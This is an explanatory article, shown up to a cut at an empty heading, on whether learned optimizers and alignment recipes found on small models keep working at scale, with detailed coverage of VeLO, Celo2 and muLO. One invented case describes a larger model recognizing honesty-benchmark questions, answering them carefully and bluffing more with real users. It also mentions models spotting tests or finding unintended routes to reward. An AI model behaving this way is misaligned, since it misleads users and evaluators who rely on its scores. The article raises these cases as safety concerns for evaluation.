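# Do training objectives discovered on small models stay safe at larger scale?

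## What is discovered, and what staying safe would mean

Automated discovery of training procedures is a branch of machine learning that uses computer search to make some of the decisions about how to train a model. The search might look for a better formula for adjusting the model, a better definition of error, or a better recipe for making a chatbot honest. Researchers also call the field meta-learning, or learning to learn. Because the search tries hundreds or thousands of candidates, people run it on small models and then use the winning procedure on large ones. Whether it still works at that scale is an empirical question, and also a safety question when the procedure is meant to make a model behave well.

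### The stages of training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. At each training step, the computer runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss. An update rule, or optimizer, converts the gradient into a small change to each weight. People fix some settings, called hyperparameters, in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps.

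Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word-piece in a very large body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence this process produces. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often good answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, something scores them with a reward, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless.

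Some of that later training relies on preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the one a human rater preferred marked. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* that developers can train a separate reward model on the pairs and then run reinforcement learning against it, or put the pairs directly into a loss function without a reward model. Alignment training is the general name for later training meant to make a model behave as its developers and users intend.

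### Two nested loops

Write $\phi$ for the weights of the model in training and $\ell_t$ for its loss on the batch at step $t$. In the notation of Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, one step of inner training, the ordinary training of a model with a candidate procedure, is

$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^{t} - U\big(\nabla \ell_t(\phi^{t});\, \theta\big)$$

The term $\nabla \ell_t(\phi^{t})$ is the gradient, $U$ is the update rule, and $\theta$ stands for the meta-parameters, the numbers that fix how the rule behaves. In plain gradient descent $\theta$ is just the learning rate, and $U$ multiplies the gradient by it. After $N$ steps, the training horizon, inner training ends with weights $\phi^{N}$, and these depend on $\theta$. The outer search, or meta-training, looks for the $\theta$ that turns out best:

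$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, L_\tau\big(\phi^{N}(\theta, \tau)\big) \big]$$

Here $\tau$ is one task, which consists of a model to train and its dataset, starting weights and loss. The search draws tasks from the meta-training distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The meta-loss $L_\tau$ is the score of the finished model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks.

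People choose $L$, and their choice affects what is discovered. Metz and colleagues scored optimizers only on the loss at the end of training. The resulting optimizers reach lower final losses than optimizers scored on the average loss, but the loss can stall or even climb partway through training because the score didn't include earlier losses.

The average covers only tasks from $\mathcal{D}$, which can be narrow. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, meta-trained optimizers on four image-classification problems with pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, using a one-layer network 32 units wide as the inner-loop model. They then used the resulting optimizers to train language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Training such a model is a task far outside $\mathcal{D}$, and the formula does not constrain how $\theta^{*}$ behaves on it.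 How well a procedure works outside $\mathcal{D}$ is called its meta-generalization, which can only be determined by testing.

### What the search can change, and how it looks

The same two loops cover four kinds of discovery. When the target is an update rule, $U$ is usually a small neural network and $\theta$ is its weights. Researchers call the result a learned optimizer. Here the term always means an update rule, not a trained model that pursues its own goals. When the target is a loss function, the optimizer is standard and $\theta$ sits inside $\ell$, so the search changes what counts as an error. Hyperparameter search keeps both formulas fixed and tunes a few numbers in them.

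A whole alignment recipe fits the notation most loosely. It may specify which examples to generate, how to filter them, which loss to use, and the order of these steps. $\theta$ is then a program plus some prose, and $\arg\min$ means only the best recipe anyone tried.

The search method depends on what $\theta$ is. If it is a list of numbers, one can differentiate through the whole inner training run to find how the final score changes with each meta-parameter. Over thousands of steps, these gradients tend to explode or vanish. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that cutting the run into short pieces prevents this but biases the gradients. Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through the run. They add random noise to $\theta$, train a model with each noisy version, and shift $\theta$ toward the versions that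 scored well. Evolution can also search over formulas by mutating and recombining small programs, but it is inefficient. Goldie and colleagues report that a single search for the optimizer Lion went through 30,000 candidates.

A language model that writes candidate code needs far fewer candidates, typically tens. Lu and colleagues stopped after about 100 loss functions. Goldie and colleagues found that using a language model works well if it has a good existing algorithm to start from. Starting there probably keeps its proposals close to methods people already understand, while an evolved neural network may not resemble those methods.

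Research agents do still more of the work: they plan experiments, run them and read the results. *Athanor* (2026) describes a campaign in which agents developed fine-tuning recipes over 500 computing jobs and requested 255 full evaluations. The agents checked the form of their training data but rarely whether it was correct. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives similar agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers, the task of reducing faults such as deception and flattery.

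### Why the search stays small

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token (a word or word-piece), about two to run the network forward and four to compute the gradient. With $N_p$ weights and $D$ tokens, total compute is therefore $C \approx 6 N_p D$. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) and many other papers use this approximation.

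In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, for example, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) searched for hyperparameters on a model with 50 million weights and 1.6 billion tokens, using about $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations per trial. Their target model had 1.3 billion weights and 26 billion tokens, which takes about $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, some 420 times as many. A thousand small trials therefore use about as much compute as two and a half large runs.

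A model with 1.3 billion weights is small by current standards. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, a figure discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. At $10^{26}$ operations per run, a thousand trials would take $10^{29}$. All 30,000 candidates of a Lion-style search, at the 50-million-weight size, would together use about one seven-thousandth of the operations in a single such run.

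The gap in training compute widens quickly with model size because larger models are also trained on more text. A common rule is 20 tokens per weight, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses it for both its small and large models. With $D = 20N_p$, training compute becomes $120N_p^2$, so a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

### What changes on the way up

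"Scale" covers several changes that usually happen together. The network gets wider (more units in each layer) and deeper (more layers). It trains for more steps, often with larger batches. The data also change, sometimes only in amount and sometimes in kind, as when an optimizer developed only on tiny images is used to train a model on English text.

The best way to lower the learning rate during training depends on how long the run will be. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested 4,842 learning-rate schedules at five training horizons, and the best schedule for a short run was never the opening stretch of the best schedule for a longer one. Short runs are therefore an imperfect guide for tuning longer ones.

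Searches also tend to undersample long runs. According to Huang and colleagues, researchers commonly draw the length of each inner run log-uniformly, which gives as many runs between 100 and 1,000 steps as between 1,000 and 10,000. Every run also starts from scratch and passes through the early steps, so the search covers the late steps least, even though errors have had time to accumulate by then.

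Alignment methods bring in two further changes, in the starting model and in capability, meaning what the model can do. These methods begin from a model that someone has already trained, so a recipe that removes flattery from a small model has been tested only on that model's habits. A more capable model may notice that a question comes from a test, or discover a way to earn the reward that the small model never found. Researchers can plot results against width, depth and horizon and try to extend the curve, but they have no comparable measure of the difference between two starting models.

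A procedure can also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example, with made-up numbers, of a network design that saves almost no compute in a run of $10^{20}$ operations but makes a run of $10^{25}$ four times as efficient. A search on small models would probably reject that design. Small-scale search can therefore wrongly reject candidates as well as wrongly keep them, though only those it keeps can do damage later.

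### Three ways a transfer can go wrong

Suppose a team finds an update rule on models with ten million weights, all trained for 2,000 steps, and then uses it to train a model a thousand times larger. The loss falls until step 30,000, then shoots up, and restarting doesn't help. This is a visible failure, meaning that it shows up in the usual training metrics. It may waste a lot of money, but the team learns of it the same day.

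Now suppose a second team discovers a loss function that lets small models reach a given accuracy in three quarters of the usual time. On the large model, training runs smoothly but takes as long as it would have with the standard loss to reach the same accuracy. This lost benefit is easy to miss because nothing looks broken. To detect it, the team would have to train a second large model with the standard method, an expense the small-scale search was supposed to avoid.

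In a third invented case, the search selects for honesty, measured by a 500-question benchmark. The winning recipe trains small models to acknowledge when they lack an answer. On a larger model, it raises the score from 80 to 95. But the larger model has also learned to recognize benchmark questions. It answers those carefully and bluffs more with ordinary users than it did before the training. This is a quiet failure, in which the monitored metrics stay good while the property people wanted is absent or has become worse.

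When a procedure stops working at larger scale, the harm depends on what the procedure was for. If an optimizer loses its advantage, developers waste compute, but if an alignment method loses its effect, they may trust a model they would otherwise have restricted more tightly. An alignment method therefore stays safe at scale if the large model has the desired property to about the degree its score suggests. The standard is lower for an optimizer or a pretraining setting, which should not break and should not worsen any behavior that the loss does not measure.

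### A loss and an honesty score

Quiet failure is a bigger worry for alignment methods than for optimizers because the two searches measure different things. Pretraining loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss. On text it has not seen, a model can only get a low loss by predicting well, which is the purpose of pretraining. Loss tracks usefulness less closely, but still well. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat final loss on held-out text as a strong indicator of performance on later tasks.

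But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan notes, so it cannot show whether that stage made the model honest. Developers use benchmarks for that. Psychologists call the attribute that a test is supposed to measure a construct. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies the term to AI, where a score that no longer tracks its construct has lost construct validity.

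Measuring honesty can go wrong at many steps, because someone has to define honesty, write questions that call for it, collect answers, and have a rule or another model grade them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that 68 percent of the safety benchmarks it surveyed use single, isolated exchanges, which is not how people use these systems. Many benchmarks also have the weakness of being multiple-choice, so they test whether a model knows the safe answer. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) contrasts this with testing how the model tends to act.

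*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models, to check how far such tests agree. Benchmarks for the same capability mostly ranked the models alike. Benchmarks for refusal, safety detection or bias often did not, and some pairs of rankings were nearly unrelated or even opposed. The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported bias test, followed the rankings of reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and must say who is strong. The right answer is that one cannot tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not necessarily mean the tests are bad, since "bias" may refer to several different things.

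If a test partly measures reasoning, a method developed on a small model can seem to work on a larger one even if it did nothing, because the larger model reasons better and scores higher. Comparing against an untreated model of the same size removes most of this error. Some alignment tests are less affected by capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* cites a finding from the honesty benchmark MASK that honesty does not rise with general capability. Capability benchmarks have flaws too, so the clear contrast is between loss and benchmarks of any kind. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites an audit of 445 capability benchmarks that found weaknesses in nearly all of them.

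The more recipes a search tries, the more the winner's benchmark score tends to overstate how good it is. If 250 recipes were equally good at making a model honest, and each benchmark score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the top-scoring recipe would beat the average by between five and six points through luck alone. Retesting on new questions of the same type would expose this kind of luck, but not a recipe that won by teaching the model to please the grader, because the same grader would mark the new answers.

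## VeLO, a learned optimizer that fell behind on large models

Searches for optimizers avoid most of these grading problems because their score is a loss. An optimizer can still fail at larger scale, and the best-documented case is VeLO (versatile learned optimizer), which Metz and colleagues at Google released in 2022. It trained small models faster than almost any hand-designed rule, but its advantage shrank as the models grew, and it eventually fell behind. Metz and colleagues looked for such failures themselves and published the results.

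### Earlier learned optimizers

Researchers usually compare learned optimizers with Adam, a hand-designed rule that keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced such rules with a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and proposes a change to each weight separately. They meta-trained it on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 units, for 100 steps at a time. It still outperformed Adam when they doubled the classifier's width, added a second layer or ran it for 200 steps. But it failed when they replaced the classifier's activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, with another common one.

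Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, meta-trained a more elaborate recurrent optimizer on small optimization problems, none of them neural networks, and then used it to train two large image classifiers. For the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps it kept pace with optimizers that people had tuned for those models. It then stopped making progress, which a test of only the early steps would have missed. The loss of one classifier, Inception V3, settled at about 6.5, compared with 6.9 for guessing evenly among the dataset's 1,000 categories.

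### How VeLO computes an update

An update rule runs on every weight at every step, so a learned one can't be large. VeLO therefore uses two networks. A tiny one, with two hidden layers of four units, runs on each weight. It is too small to hold good strategies for every kind of model, so a bigger network configures it. The bigger network is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 512 units. At each step, it runs only once per tensor, a block of weights such as the matrix that connects two layers. It outputs mixing coefficients, which blend a stored bank of settings into the weights of the tiny network for that tensor. This gives each tensor its own update rule, which can change during training.

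The tiny network's inputs resemble Adam's. They are running averages of the gradient over about 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and a running average of the squared gradient. The LSTM receives summaries of these numbers for the whole tensor, plus a shared signal that lets the layers coordinate. It also receives the training loss and the fraction of the run that is over, neither of which Adam uses. The loss is converted into features that run from about −1 when it is falling to 1 when it is diverging. For the fraction, VeLO computes $\tanh\big(10(t/T - s)\big)$ for nine values of $s$ between 0.03 and 1.1, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the planned total. The resulting features act like switches that flip one after another as training proceeds.

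The change to a tensor $p$ is then

$$\Delta p = 0.001\; d\; e^{\,0.001\, c_{\mathrm{lr}}}\; \lVert p \rVert_2$$

where $d$ is the tiny network's output for each weight, $c_{\mathrm{lr}}$ is a step-size signal from the LSTM, and $\lVert p \rVert_2$ is the overall size of the tensor's weights. (The tiny network has a second output that also scales the step, which this formula leaves out.) Larger weights thus get larger steps.

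The user supplies only $T$ and has no learning rate to tune. VeLO learned its own schedule during meta-training. Its steps grow quickly at first, shrink, grow slowly through the middle of the run and shrink again at the end, when the loss drops steeply. A mediocre loss halfway through the run may therefore be normal.

VeLO's updates take about 46 times as much computation per weight as those of plain gradient descent. On a very large model, computing the gradient takes so much longer than the update that the difference hardly matters. Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO would add about 2 percent to the computation in each training step for PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights.

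### The meta-training run

To improve VeLO's own weights, $\theta$, the team used evolution strategies. In its simplest form, one estimate of the meta-gradient is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(\theta + \sigma\epsilon) - L(\theta - \sigma\epsilon)}{2\sigma}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. The two training runs behind each estimate share the same starting weights and data, so they differ only in the sign of the noise. A single estimate is still very noisy, and each update averaged tens of thousands of them.

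Losses on different tasks also have different scales, so Metz and colleagues rescaled each task's estimate to the same length before averaging. A task's influence then depended only on how often it came up.

A program generated VeLO's training tasks by choosing a type of model, a dataset, a size and an activation function. The types included image classifiers, autoencoders (networks that compress their input and reconstruct it), language models and other learned optimizers. The simplest classifiers were 8 to 128 units wide and worked on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. For variety, the program sometimes delayed the gradients, lowered the numerical precision or rescaled the weights. But it favored tasks that ran fast, and under the strictest time limit, which applied to more than half of the draws, it produced only image models. Training a large language model was about as different from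 the typical generated task as a common training task could be.

Meta-training VeLO took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. The team had enough compute for only one full-scale run, and they steered it by hand. After 17 days they moved to larger tasks because VeLO was overfitting to the smallest ones. When it began to diverge on some evaluation tasks, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and doubled the batch size. Finally, they raised the maximum length of the inner runs from 20,000 steps to 200,000 because VeLO did badly on long runs. They call the process ad hoc and hard to replicate. It could also fix only faults that appeared on tasks small enough to test during meta-training.

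### Results on small models

The main test was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 hand-designed tasks that resemble the meta-training tasks. Each takes less than an hour on a single chip. Metz and colleagues ran VeLO once per task and compared it with 15 hand-designed optimizers, trying about 15 learning rates for each. VeLO beat all of them on every task. It also beat NAdamW, a flexible variant of Adam, on more than 85 percent of the tasks, although NAdamW had 1,000 trials per task, each with different settings.

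On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than 40,000 steps to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000. Some of this speedup comes from the choice of baseline, since Adam had a tuned but constant learning rate and people usually lower the rate during training. On a broader set of 109 tasks, VeLO's median speedup was 3.25 times over constant-rate Adam. Over a group of baselines that included Adam with a decaying rate, it was 2.18 times, which is still a large gain for an optimizer that needs no tuning.

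VeLO also did very badly on some tasks in the broader set. On the worst 5 percent of tasks, Adam matched VeLO's performance in at most 3 percent as many steps. VeLO struggled most with training other learned optimizers and with tasks whose gradients came from evolution strategies, even though its meta-training had included both.

### A divergence with a known cause

VeLO's problems with language models began at 100 million weights. Metz and colleagues trained models of this size on 20 billion tokens with various batch sizes, and many of the runs diverged. They found that the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, kept growing until the computer could no longer represent them precisely enough. They attribute this to the models being much larger than the ones in meta-training. The update formula may have contributed, since bigger weights lead to bigger steps, which can make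 the weights bigger still.

To fix the instability, the team used a form of weight decay, adding a small penalty on the size of the weights to the loss, with a coefficient of $10^{-6}$. The penalty changes the gradients that VeLO receives, so VeLO itself did not need to change. Training became stable, and with small batches VeLO beat Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, even after the team had tuned Adafactor's learning rate. However, the fix added a hyperparameter to VeLO, which had been promoted as having none.

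The cause of the divergence had been building up before it showed in the loss. These language models rescale their activations before each block of layers, so the weights can probably grow for quite a while with little effect on the predictions. A plot of activation sizes would have shown the problem earlier than the loss curve did.

With very large batches, VeLO did worse than Adafactor on a model with 100 million weights, even after the repair. On smaller Transformers (the network design behind current language models), 128 and 512 units wide, VeLO had tolerated batches about ten times as large as Adam could before results suffered. Large batches are useful because they let developers spread a run over more chips. The runs on the larger model looked healthy, and the team could tell that VeLO had lost its advantage only because they had trained the same model with Adafactor at several batch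 sizes.

### Beyond 500 million weights

Metz and colleagues found that VeLO fell behind on several kinds of model once the models had more than about 500 million weights. Few of the meta-training tasks had used models with even 25 million weights, 5 percent of that size.

The clearest evidence comes from vision transformers, which apply the Transformer design to images. The team trained a series of them on 900 million images. VeLO matched or beat Adam on the mid-sized versions, began to fall behind at about 300 million weights, and was clearly worse on the largest, ViT-H/14, which has 650 million. The comparison was demanding because researchers had spent more than a year tuning Adam's settings for these models. A team without that history would have seen a smoothly falling loss and a usable model, so here too VeLO lost its benefit at scale but still trained the model successfully.

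The largest test of VeLO trained a language model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of text. Training was unstable even with weight decay. VeLO also did worse at each step than an untuned Adafactor baseline, although VeLO's batches were four times as large. The failure was visible in the loss curve even without this comparison.

But this result comes from a single run, and the model differed from those used in meta-training in more than size. It had 32 layers, while the Transformer language models in meta-training had at most eight. The software also forced VeLO to treat each layer separately, which disabled the signal that normally coordinates them. That restriction alone probably doesn't explain why VeLO fell behind, because VeLO had the same restriction on a 300-million-weight language model and still kept up with a tuned baseline.

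Two of three smaller tests showed signs of the decline. Metz and colleagues trained three kinds of network at many widths, for 10,000 steps each. On an autoencoder and an image classifier, VeLO's lead over Adam shrank as the networks got wider, until Adam caught up or moved ahead. On a five-layer Transformer, the lead held steady, and VeLO got better results with 10 million weights than Adam did with 100 million. A team planning a large language model would naturally have looked at the Transformer test, which showed no sign of the decline.

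VeLO learned part of what scaling requires: it took smaller steps on wider Transformers, though nobody programmed it to. *Train Small, Generalize Large* (2024) still lists much wider models and longer runs as VeLO's two known weaknesses. The paper combines learned optimizers with μP, a set of rules for adjusting training to a network's width.

### Longer runs and trained starting points

VeLO's results also worsened as runs approached 200,000 steps, and worsened further in longer runs. The clearest example is a graph network, a model that treats a crystal as atoms joined by edges, which the team trained to predict the energies of materials. VeLO did better in 46,000 steps than a tuned Adam did in 184,000, and it stayed far ahead up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than Adam and worse than in its own shorter runs.

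The limit of 200,000 steps was the length of the longest run in meta-training. Before the final phase of meta-training, the longest run was 20,000 steps, and VeLO was unstable on some runs of up to 100,000 steps. Meta-training on longer runs fixed this, so the limit thus rose with the length of the meta-training runs. To keep VeLO within the limit, the team provides an optional wrapper for when a user asks for more than 150,000 steps. It adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, so that VeLO makes fewer updates.

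A team that does only the long run can easily miss this kind of failure, because the run finishes with a plausible loss. The team can check for it with a shorter run of the same model, which takes less compute. The shorter run has to be separate because VeLO's updates depend from the start on the planned number of steps. The first half of a long run therefore doesn't behave like a complete run of half the length.

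The same dependence causes trouble when continuing to train a finished model. Metz and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on 620 tasks, each with 20,000 total steps split between two VeLO runs. Letting VeLO run past its planned end was the worst option in 52 percent of cases, and the loss tended to rise slowly. Restarting VeLO from scratch on the trained model often caused a large spike in the loss, followed by a partial recovery. The best option was to keep VeLO's memory and raise the planned number of steps, which came close to matching a single uninterrupted run.

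VeLO also produced a spike in the loss when it took over a model that Adam had trained. Its meta-training had only included models that started from random weights. This seriously limits its use in fine-tuning and alignment training, which start from trained models. The spike is visible right away, but the slow drift is harder to recognize because the loss can rise temporarily in a normal VeLO run.

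### Reinforcement learning and self-training

The team also used VeLO to train a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, to walk. This was a reinforcement learning task, a type absent from VeLO's meta-training. With PPO, a standard method, the robot learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than when it was trained using Adam with default settings. With evolution strategies, it learned only to stand still, and VeLO never escaped this local optimum, a behavior that small changes don't improve.

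The network that controlled the robot had four layers of 32 units, well within the range of sizes VeLO was trained on, so the failure came from the type of task. Similarly, the optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues worked on a wider network but not with a new activation function. The PPO run looked like ordinary learning that levels off, and its shortfall showed only next to Adam's curve. With the other method, the robot didn't move, which anyone watching the simulation would notice.

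In a last experiment, Metz and colleagues used VeLO to meta-train a new optimizer with VeLO's own architecture, on about 4,000 machines. The meta-training quickly diverged. VeLO made steady progress training an older type of learned optimizer, but the team concluded that self-improving optimizers were not yet achievable.

### Held-out data and an independent test

All the results so far concern training loss, which the search optimized. Users care more about performance on held-out data, where VeLO was less consistent. Metz and colleagues tested it on six larger tasks from the industry consortium MLCommons's benchmark for training algorithms. On training loss, VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam trials on five of the six. On held-out data, it did substantially worse than Adam on one of those five, the image classifier ResNet-50, because it severely overfitted. The graph network for materials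 had a similar problem, which the team fixed by capping the size of the gradients.

Of VeLO's failures, this one came closest to going unnoticed, because the measure the search had optimized looked fine while the model performed worse. It stayed minor because developers can easily measure loss on held-out data and routinely do.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently compared VeLO on four MLCommons tasks with standard optimizers that they had not tuned themselves. Contrary to the original claims, they found that VeLO has a critical hyperparameter that needs tuning for each problem, doesn't necessarily find better solutions than its competitors, and doesn't reduce the training loss faster. VeLO did do well on some of the held-out targets.

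The two teams are closer on the first point than they seem. Metz and colleagues advertise an optimizer without hyperparameters, but their appendix describes the planned number of steps as the one hyperparameter left to the user. A team that doesn't know how long its model needs to train has to try several step counts. The original appendices also support the second conclusion, with more than the ResNet-50 result. On a translation task, VeLO beat all 20 Adam trials but lost once Metz and colleagues gave Adam 100 trials.

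The third conclusion is the real conflict. VeLO's schedule may explain some of it, because an optimizer that makes its fastest progress at the end of training looks slow when measured earlier. Rezk and colleagues also departed from the original test procedure in several ways. Their four tasks are too few to overturn the results on 83 small ones, but they better represent what people would want to use VeLO for. Metz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

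Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025) report in *PyLO* that researchers seldom use VeLO, which they attribute mainly to practical obstacles such as its overhead per step and the lack of a version for PyTorch, the most popular machine-learning software. They built a PyTorch version and found that adding weight decay and a hand-designed learning-rate schedule could improve learned optimizers substantially. Both additions bring back settings that VeLO was supposed to make unnecessary. Others redesigned the optimizer itself, and *Celo2* (2026) reports better results than VeLO on large tasks after far less meta-training.

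## Celo2 and other small learned optimizers that scaled further

VeLO's search controlled nearly everything about an update, including its size, and its designers responded to failures mostly with more meta-training. An approach that takes less compute is to design by hand the parts of an update rule that tend to fail on large models and learn only the rest, so that errors in the learned parts can do less damage.

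*A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers* (Almeida, Winter and colleagues, 2021) took this approach before VeLO. Its learned network adjusted the hyperparameters of an ordinary optimizer a few times per run, rather than changing the model's weights directly, and expressed each adjustment relative to the current value. This sped up a language-modeling task 2.5 times, although that task used over 100,000 times as much compute as the meta-training tasks.

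### Celo

*Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) left more to the search than that, but less than VeLO did. In its optimizer, a tiny network computes an update for each weight, and an LSTM multiplies all the updates by one number per step, like a learning-rate schedule. The LSTM receives only the loss and the fraction of the run completed, because statistics of individual tensors can look very different on a new model. The team meta-trained the update network first, froze it, and then meta-trained the LSTM.

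Celo's meta-training took 24 hours on one GPU and used the four tiny image tasks that Huang and colleagues later adopted. Moudgil and colleagues then tested Celo on 17 tasks from VeLOdrome, for 2,000 steps each. They divided tuned Adam's final loss by the learned optimizer's and averaged the middle half of these ratios, so a score above 1 means the learned optimizer beat Adam. Celo scored 1.20, and a reduced version of VeLO with the same meta-training scored about 1.0. The original VeLO scored 1.41, though the test tasks resembled its own meta-training tasks.

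In the small tests, Celo's score fell to 1.06 when the team replaced its learned update rule with Adam's and kept a learned scheduler. But the version with Adam's rule did better on the much larger MLCommons tasks. It trained the models, though not as well as tuned baselines did, while the full Celo was unstable.

### μLO and wider networks

Width causes trouble because each unit in a network adds up contributions from all its inputs. If a layer has eight times as many inputs and every weight changes by the same amount in a coordinated direction, the unit's output changes eight times as much. Developers therefore usually have to retune the learning rate at each width, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes.

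μP corrects for width by formula. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *µLO*, built it into two learned optimizers, one with VeLO's architecture and one simpler. In hidden layers, they divide the learned update by the layer's number of inputs, so a layer with 8,192 inputs gets updates one-eighth as large as a layer with 1,024. They also adjust the starting weights and the output layer. The search still learns everything else, including how update sizes vary over time.

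They meta-trained on three-layer image classifiers 128, 512 and 1,024 units wide, for 1,000 steps per run. The simpler optimizer needed about 100 GPU-hours. For comparison, they meta-trained the same two designs without μP on the same tasks with the same budget. On the widest test networks, the versions without μP diverged within 1,000 steps or failed to reduce the loss. The μP versions trained all of these networks smoothly for 5,000 steps. The networks included image classifiers 8,192 units wide and Transformers whose width the paper gives as 3,072 in one place and 4,096 in another.

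The simpler μP optimizer had an average rank of 1.6 among six optimizers on the widest networks, ahead of Adam with μP at 2.6 and AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately, at 3.8. This comparison is less clean because Thérien and colleagues tried more than 500 settings for each hand-designed optimizer, but only at width 1,024, so AdamW ran on the widest networks with settings tuned on smaller ones. All of the rankings are also based on training loss.

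The μP versions also stayed stable on networks with 16 layers and in runs of 25,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training length, even though the theory covers only width. Thérien and colleagues suspect that steadier activations explain this. In one of the long runs, an optimizer without μP diverged only after 8,000 steps, so a 5,000-step test would not have revealed the problem.

### How Celo2 computes an update

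Three of Celo's four authors then removed the step size from the search entirely in Celo2, an optimizer released in February 2026. For each weight matrix, Celo2 first updates running averages like VeLO's and some summaries of the matrix's rows and columns. It then rescales each of these features to a typical size of 1 across the matrix.

A tiny network with two hidden layers of eight units then takes the features for one weight and outputs one number. Applying it to every weight gives a matrix of proposed changes. A fixed procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration then approximately orthogonalizes the matrix, which evens out its strength in different directions so that a few don't dominate the update. This step comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that applies it to a running average of the gradient.

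Finally, Celo2 normalizes the result and changes the weights. If $D$ is the orthogonalized matrix, with $n$ entries $D_i$, the new weights are

$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \eta_t\,\frac{D}{\mathrm{rms}(D)} - \eta_t\,\alpha\,p_t, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(D) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i D_i^2}$$

The search sets only the few hundred numbers inside the tiny network. The user chooses the learning rate $\eta_t$, its schedule and the weight decay $\alpha$. In the language-model runs, AdamW updates the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and other weights that don't form hidden-layer matrices. A simpler variant, Celo2-base, leaves out the orthogonalization and uses the learned rule for all weights.

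### What normalization prevents

Suppose a tensor has four weights, and the tiny network outputs 0.1, −0.7, 0.5 and −0.5. For simplicity, this example omits the orthogonalization. The mean of the squares is 0.25, so the rms is 0.5. Dividing by the rms gives a normalized update of 0.2, −1.4, 1 and −1. With a learning rate of 0.001, a typical weight changes by 0.001.

On a much larger model, unfamiliar inputs might make the same network's outputs three times too large, giving 0.3, −2.1, 1.5 and −1.5. The rms also triples, to 1.5, so the normalized update doesn't change. Without normalization, every step would be three times too long, and the network couldn't correct this because its weights are fixed after meta-training.

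Such errors compound if the step length also grows with the weights, as in VeLO. Weights that grow by 0.01 percent per step become 2.7 times as large after 10,000 steps. At 0.03 percent they become 20 times as large. Celo2's formula rules out this kind of runaway growth. Its normalized update always has an rms of 1, so

$$\mathrm{rms}(p_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta_t\alpha)\,\mathrm{rms}(p_t) + \eta_t$$

and weights that start with an rms below $1/\alpha$ can never exceed it. With the weight decay of 0.1 that the language-model runs used, the ceiling is 10. That is far above the size of typical weights, but it holds for a model of any size and for any output of the tiny network.

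Normalization can't correct an update that points in the wrong direction, and it doesn't determine how long a step should be. *Celo2* reports best learning rates of 0.000464, 0.0002 and 0.00002 for language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights, so the largest model needed steps about 23 times shorter than the smallest. People tuned the learning rate through trial runs at each size. Celo2 therefore transfers further than VeLO partly because it no longer has to transfer step length, the quantity that depends most on scale.

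### Meta-training in 4.5 hours

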